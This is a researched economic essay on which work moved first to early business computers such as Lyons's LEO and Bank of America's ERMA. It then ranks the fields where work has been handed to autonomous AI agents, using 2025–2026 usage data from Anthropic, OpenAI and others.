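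The first electronic computers did calculations for armies and scientists. *The first business computer* (Land, 2000) describes ENIAC, an American machine of the 1940s, as working exclusively on military, scientific and engineering problems. When two managers from the British catering firm J. Lyons visited American computer projects in 1947, they found that few of the pioneers had thought about business uses. The insurer Prudential was ahead of most and planned to use a computer for premium bills and actuarial calculations.

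Business uses followed in the 1950s. Lyons ran weekly accounts for its bakeries by computer from 1951 and a payroll from 1954. Bank of America began using a computer system for cheques in 1959. Airlines computerised their reservations in the 1960s. Spreadsheets reached desktop computers at the end of the 1970s, and in the 1980s many engineers moved their design and simulation work from large shared machines to workstations.

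An industry's early rank in computer use only moderately predicted its later rank. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) ranked 62 American industries by the share of computers and software in their capital. The rankings for 1961 and 2001 had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between rankings ten years apart rose from 0.65 for 1961 and 1971 to 0.91 for 1991 and 2001. A forecast based on the first decade of business computing would therefore have relied on the least reliable ranking.

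### How Lyons checked its payroll

Lyons made tens of thousands of small sales a day, with a profit of a fraction of a penny on each, so the cost of paperwork mattered. The two managers told the board that a computer could handle any variation in clerical procedure if someone set out the conditions governing it in advance. They expected a machine costing about £100,000 to save at least £50,000 a year. Nobody sold one, so Lyons built its own and called it LEO, for Lyons Electronic Office.

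Lyons planned to make payroll the first job on its LEO computer. According to the Centre for Computing History's *L1 Payroll Job Specification Draft*, the team decided that payroll was too complex for a trial. The magnetic tape equipment meant to carry its data also failed. David Caminer, who was in charge of LEO's applications, therefore chose a smaller job that needed little input or output. This job, Bakery Valuations, calculated the costs, earnings and margins of Lyons's baked goods. Ferry (2026), in *Frank Land obituary*, dates its first run to 29 November 1951 and calls it the world's first commercial job on a stored-program computer. Lyons could have checked either job against its clerks' figures, so ease of checking doesn't explain why Bakery Valuations came before payroll.

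Aris (2000), in *Inventing Systems Engineering*, describes how the LEO team guarded against errors:

1. A second programmer read each program before it ran on the computer.
2. Operators keyed the data twice and compared the two versions.
3. The program rejected entries that weren't credible.
4. The program also calculated reconciliations, which are figures that should agree if the machine has worked properly.
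5. In parallel running, clerks went on calculating the pay by the old method while the computer did the same work. Staff then explained every difference, and the computer wasn't always the one at fault.

Trial runs of the payroll began in June 1953 and the system went live the following February. Parallel running was tedious and expensive because Lyons had to do the same work twice. The process got quicker with experience. When the Ford Motor Company ordered a payroll in 1955, the LEO team copied much of the code from Lyons's payroll, began parallel running in November and went live in December.

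Lyons did not hand over the work as soon as LEO passed these tests. Caminer (2003), in *Behind the Curtain at LEO*, recalls that the payroll was ready in the autumn of 1953, but John Simmons, the director responsible, held it back because Lyons had no second machine. Once the payroll went live, Lyons still limited it to about 10,000 employees until another computer was available. Parallel running could show that LEO had calculated last week's pay correctly, but Lyons still needed a way to pay people if the machine broke down before payday. The delay had more to do with the consequences of a failure than with the difficulty of detecting one.

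The clerks also kept calculating one part of the payroll, a bonus that depended on a group's output. They had rules for calculating it, but Caminer preferred to leave a job incomplete than risk its reliability. The clerks worked out each person's share, and the computer added it to the rest of the pay.

In October 1954 Lyons computerised a job that it couldn't check in the same way. About 200 teashops each ordered hundreds of products every afternoon for the next day. Caminer noticed that a shop's orders followed a pattern for each day of the week, so the computer suggested an order and the manageress telephoned any changes. Lyons had no earlier system to compare these suggestions with, and nobody could say exactly how many buns a shop should order. But the manageress knew her shop and could correct a bad suggestion before it did any harm. Lyons computerised this job only eight months after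 the payroll, which suggests that a person's quick approval could replace an exact check.

### What Bank of America's machine left to people

After the Second World War, Bank of America was gaining 23,000 current accounts a month. The Computer History Museum's *ERMA can do it* reports that branches had to close at two or three in the afternoon to finish the day's paperwork. In 1950 the bank asked the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) whether a computer could do this work. SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking* describes the computers of the time as unreliable, poor at taking in and printing out data, and used mostly for science.

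The result was ERMA, the Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting. *Manufacturing the ERMA banking system* (McKenney and Fisher, 1993) reports that it was demonstrated successfully in 1955 and that General Electric and the bank then produced 32 systems. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, ERMA entered service on 14 September 1959 and could by then process 50,000 accounts a day. Pantelidou's *ERMA* reports that it replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, most of them women.

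ERMA took over only part of the job of handling a cheque. Time's *BANKING*, written when the bank unveiled the machine, explains that ERMA read each customer's account number from characters in magnetic ink, while operators typed in the amount. The machine then updated the accounts and printed monthly statements. The bank had changed the cheque so that the machine could read the account number, but customers still wrote the amount by hand.

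People also dealt with the exceptions. Rejected cheques had to go back to the original branch within a time limit. In *ERMA*, a General Electric account, Trotter attributes much of the original machine's complexity to this requirement.

Bookkeeping is well suited to checks that take little work. For example, a clerk can add up a batch of cheques separately and compare this control total with the sum of the entries. A mistyped amount makes the totals differ. But if the machine charges a cheque to the wrong customer, the totals still match, and the error may go unnoticed until someone reads a statement.

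### Was computing time a cheap input?

Computing time was extremely expensive. Aris recalls that programmers spent long hours removing single instructions from LEO's programs because their time was cheap compared with the machine's. If "cheap input" means cheap computing, the hypothesis fails here. Computers were first used for work whose answers were very valuable, much as steam engines were adopted early in Cornish mines, where copper was valuable and coal was expensive.

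The same thing happened on a small scale at Lyons. Our Computer Heritage's *Programming and software for the LEO I computer* (2011) records that the Ministry of Supply, which equipped the armed services, offered £300 for ballistic calculations in November 1951, the month of the first bakery job. Other customers wanted weather forecasts and calculations of flutter, a dangerous vibration in aircraft.

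The hypothesis fits the evidence better if the input is data. Caminer explains that scientific work typically needed little data and a lot of calculation, and produced few results. To calculate a shell's path, ENIAC needed a few starting figures and then ran many repetitive steps, and the only result required was usually where the shell landed. A payroll, by contrast, needs new figures and a printed slip for every employee every week.

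A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a job involves $n$ calculations and $q$ items of data. Each calculation costs $h$ by hand and $m$ by machine, and putting an item of data into a form the machine can read costs an extra $k$. If $h$ is greater than $m$, the machine is cheaper when

$$\frac{n}{q} > \frac{k}{h-m}$$

so jobs with many calculations per item of data move first. To take invented figures, let $h$ be 1 penny, $m$ half a penny and $k$ 2 pence. The machine then pays for any job with more than four calculations per item. If computing becomes free, the threshold falls only to two. Jobs with less calculation than that stay with clerks until someone finds a cheaper way to enter the data.

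This fits what happened at Lyons and Bank of America. Caminer estimates that the failed tape equipment delayed Lyons by two years, even though the computer could already do the arithmetic. Magnetic ink made it cheaper for the bank to get account numbers into ERMA. But the model assumes that people would otherwise have done the calculations by hand. Some scientific work would have taken so long by hand that nobody would have attempted it, so the gain from using a computer depends on what the answer is worth.

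Wages also mattered. Aris argues that American firms could justify simple, cautious computer systems by saving a few salaries, while British firms, whose clerks were paid less, needed more ambitious ones. In the internal memo *L1 Payroll*, Gregory (1955) estimated that running the payroll for all 21,000 Lyons employees on LEO would save the equivalent of employing 59 clerks.

### Work that people could describe in rules

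The main alternative to the easy-verification explanation is that computers took over work whose rules people could write down. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had written in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and this was true of driving through city traffic. Most adults could do it, but it wasn't routine because nobody could state all the rules they followed.

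In their model, every industry faces the same falling price of computing. Computers can replace people in routine tasks but not in others. If the price falls by 1 percent while wages for nonroutine work stay the same, an industry increases its use of routine work, by people and computers together, by

$$\frac{1-\beta(1-\nu)}{\nu}\ \text{percent}$$

Here $\beta$ is the importance of nonroutine tasks in the industry, from 0 to 1, and $1/\nu$ measures how strongly customers respond to the industry's prices. With $\nu$ at 0.5, the increase is 1.7 percent for an industry with a $\beta$ of 0.3 and 1.3 percent for one with a $\beta$ of 0.7. People meanwhile move into nonroutine work, so computers supply all the increase. The model therefore predicts that industries with the most routine work will computerise most.

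Autor and colleagues tested this on 140 American industries. They used government descriptions of occupations to estimate how much of each industry's work was routine in 1960, when hardly anyone used a computer, and compared that estimate with the share of its workers who used computers in 1997. An industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentiles higher in computer use in 1997. The relationship was statistically clear and persisted in many variations of the test, but it accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in computer use between industries.

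The result favours the rival explanation but doesn't rule out easy verification. Autor and colleagues measured routine mental work with a rating of how far a job involves "set limits, tolerances, or standards". A part made to a set tolerance is also easy to check, because someone can measure it, so the rating may reflect ease of checking as well as the existence of rules. The outcome measure is also imprecise, because it counts anyone who used a computer at work, including analysts whose tasks no computer could do.

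### Tasks that separate rules from checking

Tasks that have one property but not the other are more informative.

| Task | Could people write the rules? | Could people easily check the result? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | yes | yes, against the clerks' figures | computers, from the 1950s |
| Long scientific calculations | yes | often not | computers, from the 1940s |
| Reading the handwritten amount on a cheque | no | yes, at a glance | people, when ERMA was unveiled |
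| Making a persuasive argument | no | no | people |

Scientific calculations moved to computers before payroll did, which counts against the hypothesis that the easiest work to check moved first. People can't check a calculation by repeating all of it by hand if that would take months. They can rework a few steps or solve a simpler case whose answer they know, but they may miss errors elsewhere. Even a calculation without mistakes can give a wrong answer if its equations describe the aircraft or the weather badly. But scientific calculations also had high value and needed little data, so this case shows only that other advantages could outweigh the difficulty of checking.

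Reading handwriting is better evidence because banks had strong reasons to automate it. They handled enormous numbers of cheques, the work was expensive, and anyone who could read could spot a wrong amount. But nobody could write rules that covered every customer's handwriting, so people went on typing in the amounts. In 2003 Autor and colleagues still gave a scrawled cheque as an example of what programmed rules couldn't handle. So ease of checking was not enough for computers to take over a task.

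The group bonus at Lyons shows that having rules was not always enough either. Explaining early adoption by clear rules also risks being circular, as with Goldfarb's workable solutions for electricity, because a task may seem to have had clear rules only once someone has programmed it. Account numbers became easy for machines to read because Bank of America printed them in magnetic ink, which someone ranking tasks in 1950 would have had to foresee. Autor and colleagues credit the economist Herbert Simon with the general point that people can control a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine more flexible.

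Written rules also make work easier to check. When clerks and a computer separately calculated the same payroll, both followed the same rules, so any difference meant that one of them had made a mistake. Without such rules, two competent people may give different but reasonable answers. Much of the apparent effect of easy checking in business computing may therefore come from the rules that made both the programming and the checking possible.

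### What users had to invent for themselves

Even with good rules, an organisation had to fit the computer into its work. Caminer's teashop system is an early example. ERMA also needed a large programming effort before the bank could use it. Head (2001) complains that other histories pass over this effort.

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) call this "co-invention" in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* and study how it affected the order of adoption. They look at the switch from mainframes, large central computers that did nearly all the processing, to client/server systems, which divide the work between desktop computers and shared servers. Client/server systems were expected to be easier to use and quicker to change.

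A popular theory in the trade press was that organisations with the most complicated systems would switch first because they were the unhappiest with their mainframes. The co-invention theory predicted that they would switch last because they had the most to redesign. Other theories attributed delays to suppliers who locked customers in, or to computer departments that resisted change.

Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 percent of all large users. They recorded each site's initial software, then measured how long the site took to install its first server and to remove its last mainframe. By the end of 1994, about 60 percent had begun to install servers, but only about 15 percent were known to have removed every mainframe.

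Scientific and engineering sites moved first. A site with a lot of scientific software began about 13 percent sooner than one with mostly basic system software, and the gap between scientific sites and the most complex business sites was more than 25 percent. The sites that started last had written much of their own software for large databases and many connected users. Banks, insurers and state and local governments were among the industries that moved late. Size made no clear difference.

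The evidence gave less support to the theories about suppliers and computer departments. Sites with close ties to their mainframe supplier tended to start later, as did complex sites with a lot of their own software, but neither group was clearly slower to finish. If suppliers or computer departments had been able to block the change, the delay should have lasted.

In the adoption condition, co-invention is part of the set-up cost $F$. Banks and insurers had some of the most to gain from the next generation of computers, but they had used mainframes heavily and so had the most to rebuild. The cost of rebuilding seems to have determined the order of adoption, and they were among the last to switch. Old cotton mills were slow to electrify for a similar reason.

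The study leaves out new organisations that never owned a mainframe, which probably found the switch easier. Bresnahan and Greenstein also infer what each site was doing from the hardware it owned. The complex sites also differed in that many ran systems, such as cash machines and reservations, where a failure immediately affects customers. Some of the delay that Bresnahan and Greenstein attribute to redesign may therefore reflect the consequences of errors.

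The laboratories adopted computers before the banks, which doesn't look like the order that ease of checking would produce. A bank can tell whether its accounts balance, while a laboratory may have no independent way to confirm a simulation. However, the sites weren't rated on how easily they could check their results.

The cost of checking did matter during the switch. Many organisations ran the old and new systems side by side, as Lyons had done 40 years earlier. Bresnahan and Greenstein report that this could mean duplicating equipment and software worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for many months. As a rough measure, they counted a site as running both systems if its computing capacity rose one year and fell the next. By that measure, 10 to 11 percent of sites did so each year in the late mainframe era and about 8 percent in the 1990s. They had expected the share to rise because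 the change of system was riskier, but they think easier programming may have lowered it.

### From written rules to learned behaviour

With machine learning, nobody has to write the rules. Developers can give a system thousands of images of handwritten amounts, each labelled with the correct number, and the system adjusts itself until its answers match. The people labelling the images can recognise a badly written 7 in a second without having to explain how. Handwriting was also easy to check in the 1950s, but that didn't help computers read it then. Machine learning makes ease of checking useful because the checks can supply training data. Autor and colleagues noted in 2003 that such methods had played little part in the computer revolution of the previous decades, so we can't use the history of business computing to judge how well ease of checking predicts adoption once machines can learn.

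Machine learning may also change when people have to check the work. Lyons tested its payroll program thoroughly at the start and could then rely on it to apply the same rules every week, so most of the checking was done during set-up. To use invented figures, if testing a payroll program costs 5,000 dollars and the program then produces 500,000 pay slips, testing adds one cent to the cost of each slip. A learned system has no list of rules for a second programmer to read, and it may handle an unusual case badly after doing well on thousands of ordinary ones. If someone has to check every slip, at ten cents each, the checking costs 50,000 dollars for the same 500,000 slips and rises with every slip added.

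Where errors do little harm, a firm can test a learned system on a sample of cases instead of checking every result. An AI coding agent can also write an ordinary payroll program, which people can test the way they tested earlier software.

Another reason to expect ease of checking to matter more for AI agents than for earlier computers is that ordinary software has already taken over much of the work that people could reduce to rules. The remaining work is mostly work whose rules nobody could write or that wasn't worth programming. Whether a task has written rules can't determine which of the tasks without them go first, but these tasks still vary widely in how easy they are to check, from reading a handwritten number to judging a business strategy.

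## Where has work been handed to autonomous AI so far?

AI agents do more work in software development than in any other office field. Data analysis and report writing seem to come next. Legal work began using agents late, but its use is growing quickly. Outside offices, driverless trucks were carrying ore years before useful coding agents existed. The evidence that software development ranks first among office fields is stronger than the evidence for the order of the rest, because most of it comes from the logs of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best-known agents started as tools for programmers.

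### What agents were doing in early 2026

The broadest count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers "tool calls", the requests an agent makes to programs outside the AI model when it runs code, searches a database or sends an email. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, through which other companies build products on its Claude models. It then used a Claude model to judge from context which field each call belonged to, how risky it was and whether a person was involved.

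Software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of the calls. Agents also worked in business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, but none of these fields made up more than a few percent.

About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. In the sample, 0.8 percent of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

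The 73 percent figure could be too high or too low. In a hand check by Anthropic's researchers, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for an instruction from a user. The true share of calls with visible human involvement is therefore probably lower. But a customer's staff might also review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see, and the figure would miss that involvement.

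Claude also scored each action's autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Anthropic grouped similar actions and published the groups with the highest average scores on either measure, including these:

| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
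| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Agents don't always have the most autonomy in the field that uses them most. Software engineering had by far the most tool calls, but agents sent meeting reminders with more autonomy than they deployed bug fixes. These are extreme cases, so they don't show the average autonomy in each field. Some may also be tests. For example, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades involved real money.

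### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of them, compared with over 40 percent among people who had reached 750 sessions.

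Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from a user's message to the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic argues that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Growing trust may explain only part of the increase in auto-approval. Someone who distrusts the agent is less likely to use it 750 times, so the experienced group may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Some people may also have taken a while to change the default setting.

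Harder tasks also got less supervision. On the API, people were involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A long task has too many steps for a person to comfortably approve each one.

Most stretches of autonomous work in Claude Code were short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the decline.

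People have also begun to delegate larger pieces of work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. They used an AI model to estimate how long each request would have taken an experienced person. Among Codex users with individual accounts, the share who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. These estimates measure the size of the request, not whether the agent finished the work or did it well.

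### Does counting tool calls exaggerate software's lead?

Counting tool calls gives more weight to tasks that take many steps. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug, while a customer service agent makes four to issue a refund. A firm that delegates ten bug fixes and 500 refunds will record 2,000 calls from each agent. Bug fixes then account for half of the calls but only about 2 percent of the tasks.

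Anthropic couldn't correct for this because it had no reliable way to link separate API calls into tasks. But software's lead was large enough to remain after a fairly big correction. If the next field had 4 percent of the calls, software would still have more tasks unless its average task took over 12 times as many calls as the other field's. Software tasks might take that many more calls than simple refunds, but this is less likely for financial analysis, which can also take many steps.

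The other problem is that the sample covers only one company's models. If programmers particularly like Claude, its logs will contain more programming than the logs of other companies' models.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the tools that people publish for agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other programs. About 67 percent of the 177,000 tools were for software development and IT. Developers distribute the tools in packages called servers, and servers mainly for software and IT accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Tools for business management, finance and customer service made up 18 percent, but servers mainly for these uses accounted for only 5 percent of downloads.

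This count has its own bias towards software, since the people who publish and download such tools are often programmers. A bank that builds a private connection between an agent and its accounts has no reason to publish it. Downloads also don't show how often people use a tool.

Software's first place is fairly secure, because the two counts measure different things and both put it far ahead. Neither count is precise enough to rank the fields behind it. For example, customer service might rank higher in a count of completed tasks, because many requests take only a few steps.

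### Which workers switched to agents first?

Johnston and colleagues compared jobs by the share of each person's AI output that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They measured output in tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Codex use is a rough indicator of delegation, because about 40 percent of Codex turns used no outside tool and some ChatGPT conversations did use one.

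Among OpenAI's business customers in June 2026, engineers had switched furthest.

| Job | Codex share for the average user | Codex share of the group's total output |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Data and analytics staff | 15.2% | not given |
| Legal staff | 1.9% | 17.6% |

The two columns differ because a minority of people use agents very heavily. Suppose nine lawyers each produce 100 tokens with ChatGPT and the tenth produces 900 with Codex. The average lawyer's Codex share is 10 percent, but Codex produces half of the group's output. The average is a better guide to how many people have adopted agents, and the total to how much agents produce. Engineers rank above legal staff on both measures.

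The same order appeared earlier among OpenAI's own employees. In January 2026 its engineers already got more than half of their AI output from Codex, while legal and recruiting staff got almost none from it. The share for legal and recruiting rose to about 20 percent by early April and to about 75 percent within another month, so they trailed the engineers by only months.

Other companies may not catch up so fast. OpenAI's employees know the technology well and can use it without limits, and the company ran training sessions during the rapid rise. Outside OpenAI, only 17.3 percent of active users at business customers, and fewer than 1 percent of those with individual accounts, had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

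### When a lawyer uses a coding agent

People in other occupations can use a coding agent without delegating much of their usual work to it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model was able to infer the user's occupation in about 70 percent of sessions, using clues such as file names and vocabulary.

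Software and other computing jobs formed the largest group. Business and finance came next, followed by arts, design and media, then management, then the sciences. The fastest-growing groups outside software were management, sales and legal occupations.

People outside software jobs did nearly as well as programmers. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to get what they wanted and there was hard evidence for it, such as software passing its tests. Among sessions that changed code, 34 percent were verified successes for people in software jobs, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. With partial successes included, the figures were 89 and 88 percent. Anthropic could not tell whether people went on to use the code.

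But these sessions may still be software work. If a lawyer asks Claude Code to write a program that finds missing clauses in contracts, Anthropic counts the user as a legal worker even though the agent is writing software. The lawyer may then leave that search to the program but still negotiate and approve the contracts personally.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* also reports that staff in non-technical jobs regularly used Codex for coding, automation and debugging. Coding agents can therefore spread quickly across occupations while still doing mostly technical work, so their spread will look broader in a ranking of occupations than in a ranking of tasks.

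Even in coding, people kept many of the decisions and delegated mostly the execution. In the average Claude Code session, they made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished. They made only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

### The same work can get more autonomy in a different product

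Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared Claude Code with the company's chatbot and Cowork, its agent for general office work. An AI model rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. Claude Code had the higher rating for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same kind of task when they used Claude Code.

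Blog posts are a clear example. The median conversation that produced a post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median session for the same task in Claude Code contained a single human prompt. A better model doesn't seem to be the main reason, since a gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model. But the users may have differed, because someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post is probably already used to delegating.

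We should be careful about using these ratings to rank fields, because they measure how much judgment the system exercises, which is only one part of autonomy. They don't measure whether anyone supervises the work. Websites, games and presentations scored highest. Translation and arithmetic scored lowest because they leave little to decide, even though someone can hand over a whole translation and never look at it again.

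### Is software's share falling?

Software is still the largest field of agent use, but its share is falling in the products that have figures over time. In Claude Code, data analysis and writing ordinary documents grew from about 10 percent of sessions in October 2025 to about 20 percent in April 2026. The other categories all involve planning, writing or running software, so their combined share fell from about 90 percent to about 80 percent.

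The work within software changed more. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or monitoring a system, rose from 14 to 21 percent. Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person. These make up a substantial share of activity and may be the most autonomous, so the overall mix could differ from these figures.

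OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (June 2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20 percent were knowledge workers other than developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developer group.

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), published in August, gives the growth in weekly Codex users at business customers since February:

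| Function | Growth in users |
|---|---|
| Legal | 108 times |
| Sales | 41 times |
| Recruiting | 41 times |
| Marketing | 26 times |
| Engineering | 5 times |

These multiples are easy to misread because OpenAI didn't publish the user counts behind them. If 100 lawyers and 10,000 engineers had used Codex in February, growth at these rates would give 10,800 lawyers and 50,000 engineers. Lawyers' share of the two groups would rise from 1 percent to 18 percent, but Codex would have added nearly four times as many engineers as lawyers. Very fast growth usually means a very low starting point, so the table is better evidence that legal work started late than that it has caught up.

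Changes in the products also explain some of this shift. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 as a tool that people controlled by typing commands, which suits programmers, and launched a desktop app in February 2026. Lawyers and salespeople might have adopted agents sooner if a convenient one had been available.

Chatbot data can mislead about delegation, because coding on a chat service can fall when programmers switch to agents and delegate more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 percent of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026. Coding was still the top use, at 35 percent, but it was moving from the chat service to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share.

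No one has published a repeat of the February count of tool calls, so we can't say how far software's share of all agent activity has fallen from nearly half. Most newer figures are for users or sessions, and software's share could fall on those measures even while programmers' agents take more actions.

### The most recent evidence

AI companies use AI more heavily in their own offices. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff worked six times as many hours as the employees did. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

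Anthropic's employees now delegate work on sales and contracts to agents, as well as code. The agents produce more than employees can read. Even those in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Because Anthropic sells these agents and has reorganised its work around them, its experience is a better guide to what is possible than to what most firms are doing.

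Scientists have delegated data analysis to AI much more than other parts of their work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions, released in November. Data analysis accounted for 48.1 percent of researchers' Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimated that it takes up 27.6 percent of their working time. The scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analysis. If other professions follow this pattern, the analytical part of a job will move to agents well before the rest.

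### Driverless trucks and taxis

Usage logs leave out most physical work done by autonomous machines. Driverless trucks don't run through a chatbot company's API, and people in transport, construction and food service are under-represented among Claude's users. Their work could become highly automated without appearing in any of the figures above.

Driverless trucks began regular work in mines in 2008, when the manufacturer Komatsu supplied them to the Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile. The mining company Rio Tinto began testing them the same year at an iron ore mine in the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia. By May 2022 the consultancy GlobalData had counted 1,068 driverless haul trucks worldwide, about two thirds of them in Australia. The number has probably grown a good deal since.

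Mines suited the early autonomous trucks because a mine is private land, where the operator can keep the public out and fit every other vehicle with equipment that reports its position. The trucks also repeat a few known routes, day and night. In the Pilbara, companies often have to fly drivers in and house them, so replacing a driver saves more than it would near a city.

Taxis came later. In October 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a taxi service with no one in the driver's seat to the general public. It chose the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where the streets are wide, there is little rain or snow, and the state government had welcomed driverless cars. Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and by February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 across six American metropolitan areas.

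These vehicles have more autonomy than most office agents in one respect, because the passenger chooses the destination but doesn't approve each turn, and no driver is ready to take the wheel. Staff can advise a Waymo car remotely in unclear situations. But the vehicles do only one kind of work, in places their operators have prepared for, whereas a coding agent may receive a request nobody has made before.

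### The observed order

The table ranks office work by how far people had handed it to agents by mid-2026. It ranks kinds of work where possible, but some evidence covers only occupations. Most of the evidence comes from usage logs, not from the instruction files behind the Agentic Adoption Index. The table ranks physical uses separately, by starting date, because rides and truckloads can't be compared with tool calls. Mine trucks would come first if the whole table were ranked by date. Each confidence level applies to a field's position in the ranking.

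| Position | Field | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | Writing, testing and running software | Nearly half of Anthropic's tool calls and 67% of published MCP tools; engineers switched first at OpenAI and its customers | High |
| Office 2 | Data analysis | Data staff ranked between engineers and legal staff in the figures from Johnston and colleagues; nearly half of researchers' Claude Code sessions | Medium |
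| Office 3 | Reports, presentations and marketing material | Documents and data analysis together doubled to 20% of Claude Code sessions; marketing users of Codex grew 26 times from a lower base than engineering | Low to medium |
| Office 4 | Sales, finance and customer service | No more than a few percent of tool calls each; customer service could rank higher in a count of completed tasks | Low |
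| Office 5 | Legal work and recruiting | Almost no Codex use in these departments at OpenAI in January 2026; 1.9% of the average legal user's output at other firms in June | Medium |
| Office 6 | Medical work | Agents retrieved patient records, but with little autonomy; specialised medical systems may not appear in these logs | Low |
| Physical 1 | Hauling ore in mines | Regular driverless work since 2008 | High |
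| Physical 2 | Taxi rides | Driverless service open to the public since 2020 | High |

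## Do cheap inputs and easy checking explain where AI agents are used?

People have written more instructions for AI agents in occupations whose work AI could practise with few resources and check easily. This may be mostly because people do that work on a computer. Two indices published in 2026 allow a comparison, but neither isolates ease of checking. Narrower evidence from AI research and mathematics is mixed.

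### Scoring how easily AI could learn a job

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) introduces the RL Feasibility Index, which rates how readily a developer could turn an occupation's tasks into reinforcement-learning training. The index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations, taken from the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first judged whether each task needed a physical body. About 44 percent did, and these scored zero. The model then scored every other task from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions.

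| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average score | Closest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | a program can decide whether the result is right | 5.2 | easy checking |
| Feedback | signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 | easy checking |
| Tangible output | the task leaves a product that someone can grade on its own | 6.6 | easy checking |
| Simulability | a digital copy of the setting is cheap and faithful | 5.6 | cheap inputs |
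| Observability | the necessary information is already in digital form | 5.8 | cheap inputs |
| Tool access | software can do the task through commands, without clicking around a screen | 6.6 | cheap inputs |
| Low variability | one instance of the task is much like the next | 4.4 | neither |
| Few decisions | the task doesn't need a long chain of choices | 5.4 | neither |

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink didn't design the index around the two hypotheses, so the last column is only a rough guide. If $\bar S$ is a task's average over the eight dimensions, its score is

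$$\text{RL} = \frac{\bar S - 1}{9} \times 100$$

An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

Because all eight dimensions count equally, verification has little influence on its own. A task with a 5 on every dimension scores 44, and raising its verification score to 10 lifts the total only to 51. Averaging also lets high scores offset a disqualifying low one. A task with a 1 for simulability and a 10 on everything else would score 87.5, higher than any occupation in the index, although Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call training impractical without a setting that developers can simulate.

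Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest, at about 75 or 76. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical jobs average 56, office and administrative jobs 53, and construction jobs 8.

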